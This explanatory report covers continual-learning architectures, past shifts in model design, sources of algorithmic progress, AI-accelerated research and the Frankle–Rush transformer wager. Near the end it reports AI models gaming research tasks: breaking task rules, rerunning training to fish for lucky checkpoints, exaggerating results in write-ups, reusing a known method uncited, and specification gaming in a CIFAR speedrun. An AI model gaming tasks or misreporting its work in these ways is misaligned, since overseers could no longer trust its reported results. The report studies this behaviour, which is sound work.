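Google's *Titans* (2025) gives the model a separate memory, a small network whose weights change as the model reads. The memory learns to produce a value when given its key, much like a KV cache of fixed size. Text that the memory predicts badly leads to larger changes, so it mostly stores what is surprising. For each piece of text, the update is

S_new = m × S_old − θ × gradient

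M_new = (1 − α) × M_old + S_new

M is the memory's weights, and S is a running total of recent surprise. Because S is a running total, a surprising passage also affects how the memory stores the text just after it. α is the share of the old memory that fades with each update. If α stayed at 1%, about 37% of an old memory would be left after 100 updates. The model learns during training how to set m, θ and α for different kinds of text.

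*Decision Titan* (2026), which applies the idea to RL from recorded data, summarises three ways to connect such a memory to a transformer. The model can read what the memory returns as extra context, use it to adjust the output of attention, or pass text through the memory before attention. The extra-context version did best on long texts. In a hard test that required finding one piece of information among 16,000 tokens of other text, it was right 95.2% of the time, while three earlier designs with fixed-size memories scored zero. It also averaged 52.5% on eight ordinary language tests, compared with 48.6% for a transformer and 51.4% for the best competing design.

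Forgetting was important because a memory of fixed size has to make room for new information. When the team removed the gradual fading from a version without attention, its accuracy on long texts fell from 92.7% to 85.6%.

*Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original Titans paper was difficult to reproduce because it came without code and left several design choices unclear. Titans beat GPT-4 on a test of reasoning over very long documents, but for one of those comparisons the team had fine-tuned Titans for the test.

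*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, goes further. It compares today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their past but can't form new long-term memories. In a transformer, attention adapts to every token, the MLP layers never change after training, and no part updates at a rate in between. The paper's design, Hope, adds blocks that update at different rates, for example every 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. The fast blocks pick up new information quickly but soon overwrite it, while the slow ones keep it for longer and can partly restore what the fast ones lose.

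*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a direct test of forgetting in which models learned two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang. A model that relied on ordinary in-context learning lost much of its Manchu after studying Kalamang. A version that updated at three rates did almost as well on both languages as a model that had studied only one. On a long-document test, Hope scored above 90% at 10 million tokens, but only after training for that test. Transformers were still better at finding exact details.

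All of these experiments are small by current standards:

| Design | Weights | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | 3 billion | 164 billion |
| Titans | 760 million | 30 billion |
| Hope | 1.3 billion | 100 billion |
| Llama 3 with Hope's memory added | 8 billion | 15 billion extra |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on about 270 times as many tokens as the largest of these runs. Many ideas that work in small models make little difference in large ones, so these results justify testing the designs at a larger scale but don't show that they would succeed there.

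### The cost of giving each user different weights

Changed weights can take up much less space than a long cache. If 1 billion weights change for one user, saving them at two bytes each takes 2 gigabytes, about as much as the Llama 3 cache for 6,000 tokens, and that size doesn't grow as the user writes more.

Designs that keep learning while in use are harder to serve efficiently. At present, one reading of the weights from memory can serve 100 users at once. If each user has a different version of those weights, the processor has to read 100 versions. It also has to compute the updates and, for Titans, store a running total as large as Titans' own memory. The problem is worse for Hope because almost all of its weights can change during a session.

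*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* therefore predicts that the first uses will be ones where many people share the same updates. A company might pay for one copy of a model that keeps learning from the company's code and internal documents. If that copy did the work of a senior engineer who costs $200,000 a year, it could be worth a lot of extra computation. A developer could also update one model with recent news for all its users. In both cases, someone would have to keep checking that the updates hadn't changed the model's behaviour in unwanted ways, because the model passed its pre-release tests with different weights.

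### Why networks forget

A model that keeps changing its weights can lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network learns French and then trains only on Spanish. Both languages use many of the same weights, so the updates that improve its Spanish can make its French worse, and there are no French examples to correct this.

A network that forgets an old task while learning a new one usually has enough capacity for both. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2025) points out that the same network can typically do well on both tasks if it trains on them together. Developers can therefore limit forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones, but each update then takes more computation, and they have to keep suitable old data.

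*Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, says the brain seems to solve the problem with two systems. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that hardly overlap, so the memories don't overwrite one another. The neocortex changes slowly, more like an artificial network. Language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus that keeps memories beyond the session.

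Forgetting may be less serious in large models than older research suggests. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that developers already train models on very different data in turn, from web text to RL, and that this wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Much of the earlier research used tiny networks, and later studies found much less interference in larger ones. This is good evidence that a large model can go through a few planned stages without forgetting too much. A model that learned while in use could still forget far more, because it would go through thousands of small stages with nobody choosing the data.

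### Agents that learn from one stream of experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern RL, thinks the whole approach needs replacing. In July 2026 he left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies to start Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient".

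In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can never learn everything in advance and has to keep adjusting to whatever part of the world it is in. They want the agent to learn from a single stream of its own experience. Javed says that with current methods, updating a whole model on one example badly damages what it has already learned.

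Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". One part of the cure is to give every weight its own step size, which sets how far an update can move it:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

The system would use experience to learn a step size for each weight, which sets how far that weight moves for a given gradient. With a gradient of 2, a weight with a step size of 0.1 moves by 0.2, while one with a step size of 0.0001 moves by 0.0002. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change a few suitable weights and leave the rest nearly untouched.

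Step sizes alone wouldn't keep the network able to learn. A new network starts with random weights, which give training a variety of features to build on, but training gradually uses up that variety. Continual backprop, an algorithm Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature*, keeps adding units with new random weights, and training then shows which of them are useful.

Sutton hopes to combine these methods into much better continual learning over the next couple of years. Oak Lab is a few months old, and so far the case for its approach is based more on ideas than on results with large models. Its methods would also be expensive for other developers to adopt. Javed thinks they would have to train a new foundation model from scratch rather than apply the algorithms to an existing one, because a network has to learn its step sizes along with its knowledge.

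The company's long-term goal is a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed says this is impossible with today's technology, since just keeping that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton expects hardware to become about 100 times more efficient in five to ten years. He assumes efficiency doubles every 18 months, which would make hardware only about 10 times more efficient in five years, so the goal depends on the ten-year estimate.

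An agent could also learn more from scarce experience by practising in a simulation it builds itself, which Patel calls dreaming. EfficientZero learns how an Atari game works from real play, then uses what it learned to simulate moves before making them. If it imagines 50 steps for every real one, two hours of play give it about 100 hours of practice. Patel thinks dreaming could become a fourth way to use more compute, after pretraining, RL and longer reasoning.

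Sutton and Javed also want agents to learn their own simulations, and object mainly to ones that people build. When a self-driving company's simulator is wrong, engineers have to notice and fix it, whereas an agent could correct its own model as it goes. Sutton said nobody in the field had yet built a system that learns a model and then plans with it, though he allowed there might be a counterexample. EfficientZero seems to be one. Javed narrowed the claim to models built from abstractions the agent discovered itself, which are harder to learn than a model that predicts the next moment of a game.

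An Atari game is also a very small world with a score on the screen, whereas an office includes other people, and Sutton doubts that any simulation could show what they are thinking.

### What has reached users

Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, keeps learning after release, using the 400 million or more requests it gets each day. As Javed understands it, Cursor collects this data from many users and then updates the model in one batch. Averaging over so many people prevents any one example from doing much damage. But it also means the model learns almost nothing about any one programmer's project, since someone who sees 400 suggestions a day supplies only a millionth of the data. Javed wants to teach his own copy something specific without competing with 100,000 other users.

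Patel thinks Cursor has to learn this way because weight updates need so much data. A single session that might be enough to teach a person isn't enough to improve a capable model. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a lab's compute goes to serving users, and considers it a waste that this work improves the model so little.

AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested to Patel that separate agents could learn different jobs and then pass what they learned to a central model. Patel expects each additional agent to add less. The first 1,000 agents working as consultants might each discover a lot, but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed.

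In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), a model with 27 billion weights examined its own graded answers, worked out why it was failing and edited the weights responsible, without using gradients. This made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it hadn't seen. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself, restoring more than 80% of the original accuracy on image tasks. In one family of models, only the largest could do this, and the smaller ones made no edit or broke themselves. If the ability keeps improving with size, leading models might be much better at it. But the model needed someone to grade its answers, and a single successful repair doesn't show that a model could learn every day without forgetting.

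The same paper begins by describing language models in general as "trained once and frozen". In December 2025, Patel expected labs to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and thought continual learning as good as a person's might take another five to ten years. As of early December 2026, no leading general-purpose model was known to update its own weights from use after release.

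## When developers change their methods

Whether any of these designs reaches a leading model depends on when developers are willing to switch. Of four large changes since 2017, only the move to the transformer fits well with the usual claim that developers adopt whatever learns faster.

The table runs from an early paper on each method to an early use in a leading model. Both dates involve some judgment.

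| Change | Early paper | Leading model | Delay | What developers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks to transformers | June 2017 | GPT-1, June 2018 | 1 year | Next-token prediction |
| RLHF with a reward model to DPO | May 2023 | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 14 months | The transformer, human choices, the drift penalty |
| RLHF to RLVR | July 2022 | o1, September 2024 | 26 months | The transformer, the RL loop, preference training for open-ended tasks |
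| Full attention to mixed designs | June 2020 | MiniMax-01, January 2025 | 4.5 years | Some full-attention layers, the training method |

### What each change gained

Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a fixed-size summary forward, so it can't process the 500th token until it has finished the 499th. A transformer uses earlier tokens directly and can process all the tokens in a training text in parallel, which suits graphics processors much better.

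*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared small LSTMs and transformers, none with more than 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. With an advantage that large, it isn't surprising that OpenAI used the transformer within a year of its publication. Trying it also took little compute, since OpenAI pretrained GPT-1 in a month on eight graphics processors.

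DPO changed much less. It starts from the RLHF objective given earlier, which has a known best solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / β)

Solving for the reward gives β · log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, so that term cancels. A developer can therefore leave out the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices:

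P(B preferred to A) = σ(β log [π(B) / π_ref(B)] − β log [π(A) / π_ref(A)])

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made B twice as likely as it was in the frozen copy and A half as likely. The gap is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, so the formula gives B a 53% chance of being preferred. If raters chose B, training keeps raising B's probability relative to A's.

Meta's team reported that, for Llama 3.1, DPO needed less compute than PPO and produced a model that followed instructions better. But basic DPO learns only from previously collected answers, and Google DeepMind's exploration team found that methods without a reward model did worse in its setup. Developers adopted DPO mainly because it was simple and took little compute, and many kept using reward models elsewhere.

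RLVR was a bigger change, and learning speed doesn't explain it either. By Ord's count, RL gives a model far less information per token than pretraining does. But RLVR rewards correct answers, which developers cared about more than answers that people like. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiment, RL on automatically checked tasks raised accuracy on the AIME from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Researchers at Salesforce were already rewarding a code-writing model for passing tests in 2022, two years before o1. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, suggests in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that RL began to work partly because base models had become good enough to earn some reward without help. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, so a developer who wanted to switch earlier would have needed a better base model.

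### Cheaper attention

Long contexts need a lot of memory for the KV cache. In the original transformer, each attention head stores its own keys and values. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how a 2019 variant called MQA made longer contexts practical by cutting this memory, although MQA performed worse. Later variants recovered most of the lost performance.

In one of them, GQA, groups of heads share keys and values. Llama 3 70B has 64 heads in each layer but stores only eight sets of keys and values, which reduces storage from about 2.6 megabytes per token to 320 kilobytes. Google researchers described GQA in May 2023, and Meta released a Llama 2 model that used it two months later. A developer can adopt a change like this quickly because nearly everything else stays the same.

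Mixed designs go further by replacing most of the attention layers with linear attention or state-space layers, which update a fixed-size summary after each token, much as a recurrent network does. If only one layer in four keeps full attention, the cache for a million tokens in a model like Llama 3 70B shrinks from 320 gigabytes to about 80. In 2024, Nvidia compared models with 8 billion weights trained on the same data. A mixed design scored an average of 2.65 points higher than a transformer across 12 standard tasks. Models with only state-space layers had trouble copying information from their context.

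The Chinese company MiniMax used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of MiniMax-01, which has 456 billion weights. In October 2025, it went back to full attention for its M2 model. The team said that designs mixing the two had looked as good as full attention in small tests, but were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning at a larger scale. Alibaba and Moonshot published mixed designs at around the same time, so developers who had studied these designs closely disagreed about whether to use them.

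All these changes make long sessions, including RL attempts, cheaper to run, but they don't make the model learn more from each example. A developer choosing between them usually considers the cost of running the model, and may accept slightly worse learning to reduce it.

### Text diffusion

Diffusion models write text in a different order. A common kind starts with an answer of only blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps the predictions it is most confident about, and predicts the rest again. If it fills in 1,000 tokens over 50 passes, it needs a twentieth as many passes as a model that writes one token at a time, though each pass takes more work. The network that makes the predictions is usually a transformer, although people often present diffusion as a replacement for the transformer.

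Google showed an experimental diffusion language model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. It wrote 1,479 tokens per second, not counting overhead. At that speed, a million-token attempt would take about 11 minutes, compared with 2.8 hours at 100 tokens per second. Gemini Diffusion was about as good as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small conventional model, on several coding tests, but it scored 40.4% on a test of science questions, while Flash-Lite scored 56.5%.

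Diffusion would therefore speed up single attempts, but it makes the RL update harder. Policy-gradient methods require the probability that the model would write a given attempt. Developers can calculate this exactly for a conventional model by multiplying its token probabilities, but they usually have to estimate it for a diffusion model, which could have filled in the same text in many different orders. As of early December 2026, diffusion remained a specialised way to generate text quickly, and no leading developer was known to use it for its main model.

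### Why switching takes time

Developers have spent years fitting software and chips to the transformer. FlashAttention, for example, makes transformers faster on existing hardware by moving much less data when it computes attention. A new design lacks that work, so even if it needs less arithmetic, it may run slower until somebody writes equally good software for it. The developer also needs programs that serve the new design to users and generate RL attempts.

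Chips built around one architecture could worsen this problem by making that architecture cheaper to run and every alternative relatively more expensive. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Lambert expects developers to gain further orders of magnitude in efficiency by designing chips and models together. He also thinks the flexibility of graphics processors will be useful while researchers explore new architectures.

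A failed training run is also far more expensive than it was in 2018. Suppose a run with the proven design costs 1 unit, and a new design would reach the same result for 1 − s. If the new design fails, the developer has to pay for the proven run as well. With a probability p that the new design works, the expected cost is

(1 − s) + (1 − p)

This is below 1 only if p is greater than 1 − s. The developer has to be more than 70% confident for a saving of 30%, but only a little over 10% confident for a saving of 90%. The calculation leaves out the time lost to a failure and the savings on later runs. It still shows why a leading lab might sensibly turn down a modest improvement that a smaller developer would try, and why a tenfold improvement would be very hard to turn down.

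Developers can raise p by running tests at intermediate sizes, but small tests can understate or overstate a method's advantage at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. For example, if a method's advantage grows in proportion to compute to the power of 0.2, an eightfold advantage becomes 80-fold when compute increases 100,000-fold. A method could even look worse than the existing one at a small scale and better at a large one. MiniMax, by contrast, tried a design whose weaknesses appeared only in larger models.

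Even the leading labs have drawn the wrong conclusion from small experiments. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more training text. DeepMind's Chinchilla work showed in 2022 that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate. This correction took two years to find, although it required no new network or update rule. Gundlach and colleagues cite later studies that attribute the mistake partly to the small size of the original experiments. They estimate that correcting it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets.

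The gains from different improvements also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from each component they tested and expected the modern transformer to be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at small scale, but they measured a factor of 7.9. A developer who adds up the gains reported in separate papers will probably overestimate the total.

### Do labs wait until scaling stalls?

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks incentives explain when paradigms change. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he argues that new paradigms have been useful when an old one could no longer efficiently turn more compute into better results. As long as language models keep improving with scale, he writes, leading labs "won't risk pursuing" a replacement. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while the labs try proposals they already have, and then progress to resume where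 it left off.

The evidence that developers wait for a method to stall before replacing it is mixed. OpenAI adopted the transformer while recurrent networks were still improving, but the experiment cost little by today's standards. Meta adopted DPO to save compute, and MiniMax adopted linear attention to make long contexts affordable. Neither company was responding to a general stall, but both kept most of their existing systems, so Alexander would probably not call these changes new paradigms.

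The move to reasoning models comes closest to his account. OpenAI's pretraining loss improved very little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and most of its progress in that period seems to have come from post-training. But OpenAI added this new way to use compute while it was still working on pretraining. It announced o1 before it released GPT-4.5, and it later got pretraining working again.

Labs pay researchers to explore new paradigms even while scaling works. Google developed Gemini Diffusion, Titans and Hope while its main models were improving. The claim that labs pursue new paradigms only when scaling stops working is more accurate for flagship training runs, where a failure costs the most.

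His prediction of what happens after a stall is harder to test. It assumes that a workable replacement already exists. RLVR was available in 2022, but it needed better base models before it could do much, and nobody knows whether today's proposals for continual learning need them too. Developers can try several new training methods on an existing base model in a few months, but Oak Lab's approach would require training a new model from scratch.

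Alexander points out that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. He says most of that time went into scaling up, which labs wouldn't have to repeat because they already have the compute. This is a good reason to expect the next large change to spread faster than the transformer did, but a new method may still need years of research before it is ready to scale.

### Architecture, data or scale

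How much a switch would help depends on where past gains came from. Researchers often use "algorithmic progress" to mean any improvement that extra compute can't explain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term a bit of a misnomer because it also covers better data.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used more than 200 evaluations to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, this compounds to about a 22,000-fold reduction. Growth in compute still contributed more to performance than efficiency gains did.

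Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They removed individual improvements, such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order, from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of 1.5. They could account for most of the historical gain only by extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets. At that scale, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, and all the changes together reduce it by a factor of 3,360.

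Because these factors multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms:

log(352) / log(3,360) ≈ 72%

By this measure, a single change of architecture accounts for 72% of the gain the team could explain. Adding the Chinchilla correction brings the share to 88%. The totals are sensitive to small errors in the measured slopes, because the largest experiments used models with only tens of millions of weights. The team also didn't test the effect of data, and their total still differs from the earlier estimate by a factor of about 6.5.

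Millidge thinks data explains most recent progress. His main example is Qwen3, which he says has practically the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs vastly better. Qwen3's developers trained it on more text, and much more of that text resembled the tasks people test models on. He counts RLVR as the main real algorithmic improvement of recent years, though he says it also depends heavily on its data. He admits that his essay offers little detailed evidence, and he proposes testing the idea by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute.

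Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At their largest budget, 10^19 operations, the data improvements were worth a factor of 12.0 and the model improvements a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so a newer recipe helped even with older data.

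These results conflict less than they appear to. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, already a transformer, so their experiment leaves out the switch to transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues found to be the most important change. Within the transformer era, both teams found that changes to the model added less than a factor of 10 at small scale. The teams also used different measures: Gundlach and colleagues used loss, which is hard to compare between datasets, while Patel and Han used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, on which well-chosen data can help a lot.

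Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Much of it made larger training runs possible by preventing instability or reducing memory use, and experiments with small models can't measure that benefit. Large models may also gain less from careful filtering, because they have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

Scale is therefore hard to separate from the other two causes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case:

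C = min(A, T) × T

In the paper's example, capability is 25 when algorithm quality is 10 and training compute is 5. Doubling algorithm quality leaves capability at 25, because there isn't enough compute to take advantage of better algorithms. Doubling compute instead raises capability to 100. The paper adds that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and looking for such algorithms. If compute had been fixed, they might have found a different kind.

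Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, a type of transformer that uses only part of its weights for each token. Their efficiency advantage appears to grow by 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when they are compared with ordinary transformers. Rapid measured gains in efficiency therefore don't show that researchers keep finding better methods, which weakens any forecast that assumes the next one will come at a predictable time. Most years bring better data and many small improvements, and a change as large as the transformer is rare.

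### Whether AI speeds up the search

AI may be changing that pace. In late 2026, METR assessed Anthropic with unusual access to its internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held some 15 interviews over eleven weeks and examined data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

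The estimate of 1.9 from AECI scores has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier models were scored too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current speedup, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. This is consistent with nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic's pace first rose because it adopted large-scale RL. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.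 Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so outsiders can't check the part of the assessment that matters most for forecasting.

If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from research that makes training more efficient. If each normally contributes half, research has to contribute three times as much to double the overall pace while compute grows as before. If research normally contributes two-thirds, it has to contribute 2.5 times as much.

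Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so research output grows with the square root of labour. Tripling output then takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates a speedup of four to nine times at the start, and perhaps ten by now because the easiest improvements have already been made. That is close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report. But if output grew with labour to the power of two-thirds, tripling it would take only about five times as much labour.

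None of this shows that AI is inventing new training methods. Models could improve twice as fast because AI writes better code, builds more RL environments, and tests small changes more quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes an AI model doing much of the existing development work from a fairly vague prompt. The article also reports that Anthropic said Claude could handle incremental work between major paradigm shifts. That would speed up progress in most years without necessarily bringing the next paradigm closer.

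*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a more direct test of invention. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 processor-hours and asked for a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. The models had no internet access. Epoch AI compared the models' results with SDPO, the self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues, which neither model had seen in training.

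On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also slowed training. When compared at similar clock times and without the part that broke the task's rules, it achieved 15%, and that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from lucky results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups made the methods look newer and more useful than they were, so a person would have to check each result before relying on it.

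The training data for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly reimplementing SDPO, without mentioning the source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original method, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

The test covers a single invention and sets a high standard. Human researchers who tried to invent a better training method with 3,000 processor-hours would often fail too, and SDPO is known because its inventors succeeded. A lab can run thousands of agents and keep only their best result if it can reliably recognise it, but the misleading reports show why that might be hard. Epoch AI's result is still a good reason not to read METR's twofold speedup as a twofold increase in new methods.

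AI does better when the goal is easy to measure. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which models tried to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one processor. Fable 5 set a new record, though, as the title indicates, it also exploited the way the task was specified. Much of AI research has similarly measurable targets. Lambert expects AI to become extremely good at making training and inference faster. He thinks that within two or three years it could automate pretraining research for the current class of models, at least in architecture and data selection. He doesn't expect this to make the models dramatically different in nature.

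In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI is good at combining known ideas and trying them persistently, and that many advances in machine learning were of this kind. For example, researchers already knew about attention before the transformer was introduced in 2017. According to Patel, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a large team of automated researchers might have found it sooner.

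In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at the company Baseten, says it is also uncertain how much automated research could achieve, because that depends on how far the transformer trained with RL is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If it is already close, even millions of automated researchers would find little to improve. The speed at which people learn suggests that there is a lot of room for improvement, though brains work differently from chips.

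The amount of compute needed to test ideas may determine which improvements AI finds first. The transformer beat the LSTM by a wide margin in models with only a few million weights, so AI agents running small experiments could have noticed its advantage. They would have much more trouble finding a method that beats the transformer only at a thousand times that scale, because each test would use compute that the lab also needs for its next model.

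## How to forecast which architecture will dominate

People who predict a "new paradigm" often don't say what would change. The leading models could stop being transformers, RL could stop being the main source of gains, or released models could begin to update their own weights. Each could happen without the others. For example, a transformer with test-time training would update its weights as it reads, and DeepSeek has changed its architecture without changing its post-training algorithms. Forecasters therefore need a separate question about each change, with a checkable answer.

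### Criteria for each forecast

To check whether transformers still lead, a forecaster could look at how many layers use attention in the model that ranks first on the Epoch Capabilities Index on a chosen date. The leading American labs rarely publish such details, so it would help to also check the highest-ranked open-weight model, which anyone can download and inspect. If a closed lab switched architectures first, the top open-weight model would probably switch later.

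Checking whether RL is still the main source of gains is harder, because a better base model also gets more out of RL. A developer could separate the two effects by training both an old and a new base model with an old and a new RL recipe. The scores below are invented.

| | Old RL recipe | New RL recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 150 | 160 |
| New base model | 156 | 170 |

The total gain is 20 points. The new RL recipe adds 10 points to the old base model and 14 to the new one, an average of 12, so RL accounts for 60% of the gain. Its share is above 50%, so RL counts as the main source.

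The forecaster also has to decide in advance what counts as RL. It seems fair to include any method that learns from scored attempts, such as SDPO, and to credit RL with skills that a student model copies from an RL-trained teacher. Only a developer or an evaluator with access like METR's could run this test. Everyone else has to compare models with similar pretraining loss, which is much cruder.

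Users can test whether a general-purpose assistant updates its weights from conversations by teaching it an invented procedure, waiting a day, and asking it to carry out the procedure in a new session with saved notes and search turned off. If it succeeds, the first session probably changed its weights, and the developer could confirm this.

The test must specify a single user's lesson because frequent releases can look like continual learning. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on a debate Patel hosted in September 2026, O'Neill said Cursor evaluates its Composer model every five hours and deploys the new version if it has improved. O'Neill, Millidge and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, expected the time between releases to shrink from three months to a week, then a day and eventually an hour. Composer may already pass a test that requires only new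 weights within a day of use, but it would probably fail the test with the invented procedure.

O'Neill also gave a reason to expect narrow products to come first. After hundreds of small updates for one company or task, both supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation make a model lose older, more general skills. RL updates preserve those skills better but add little new knowledge. Shenfeld and colleagues reported more encouraging results with self-distillation, but those covered only three skills.

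### The Frankle–Rush wager

Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard, bet publicly that transformers would still lead on 1 January 2027, and Sasha Rush, of Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, bet against it. According to *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market on the bet, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still holds "the state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked tasks" in natural language processing on that date.

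Rush explained his side of the bet in an interview with Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*. He was interested in S4, a state-space model that did well on some tasks, and hoped that a researcher with a small budget could still invent something radically new. He had also just written a talk about how transformers had changed in five years, and had concluded that their core structure had not changed in any important way. The bet was partly about whether that would stay true for another five years.

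Even in October 2022, Rush expected to lose the wager. Developers of very large models have to plan years ahead and secure computing power, so he thought they would avoid major changes even if a better architecture existed. He also expected chips designed for transformers to reinforce that architecture's lead. He called the wager as much a bet on "the sociology of science" as on language processing.

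Rush's reasons for expecting to lose have held up well. With less than four weeks left in the bet, no leading model is known to have abandoned attention, and the best open models whose designs are public are transformers or close variants. Frankle will almost certainly win unless he and Rush agree on an unusually strict definition of "Transformer-like".

Forecasts on the forecasting platforms were less consistent. On Manifold, where people bet play money, Frankle's side stood at 56% in a copy of the market from August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. A 2024 Metaculus question covers nearly the same proposition. Its community forecast was 72% in October 2024, a few months after will_aldred and elifland posted it, and 90% in 2025, by which time only 16 people had made a forecast.

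Two of Manifold's markets are hard to reconcile. In April 2026, when the wager market implied a 36% chance that Frankle would lose, *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark* implied a 90% chance that the best model on that test before 2027 would be a transformer. It would be strange for transformers to lose their lead on most language benchmarks but keep it on the hardest mathematics one, though leading in mathematics isn't the same as leading in most language tasks. The prices are weak evidence because few people trade in these markets, and those who correct a price they think is wrong can win only play money.

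One trader gave up a bet against transformers because they now expected researchers to mostly stop searching for new architectures and work on RL methods such as GRPO. If the trader is right, success with RL makes transformers more likely to remain dominant, because labs have less need to look for alternatives.

### When a mixed design counts as a transformer

The wager's outcome is partly uncertain because the proposition doesn't define "Transformer-like". MLSys' *Do we need Attention?*, the abstract of a talk Rush gave in 2023, calls the bet an "off-hand wager". The table applies two possible definitions of "Transformer-like" to designs described earlier.

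| Design | Uses some attention | Uses full attention in most layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts transformer | Yes | Yes |
| Diffusion model built on a transformer | Yes | Yes |
| MiniMax-01 | Yes | No |
| Test-time training with an 8,000-token window | Yes | No |
| State-space layers only | No | No |

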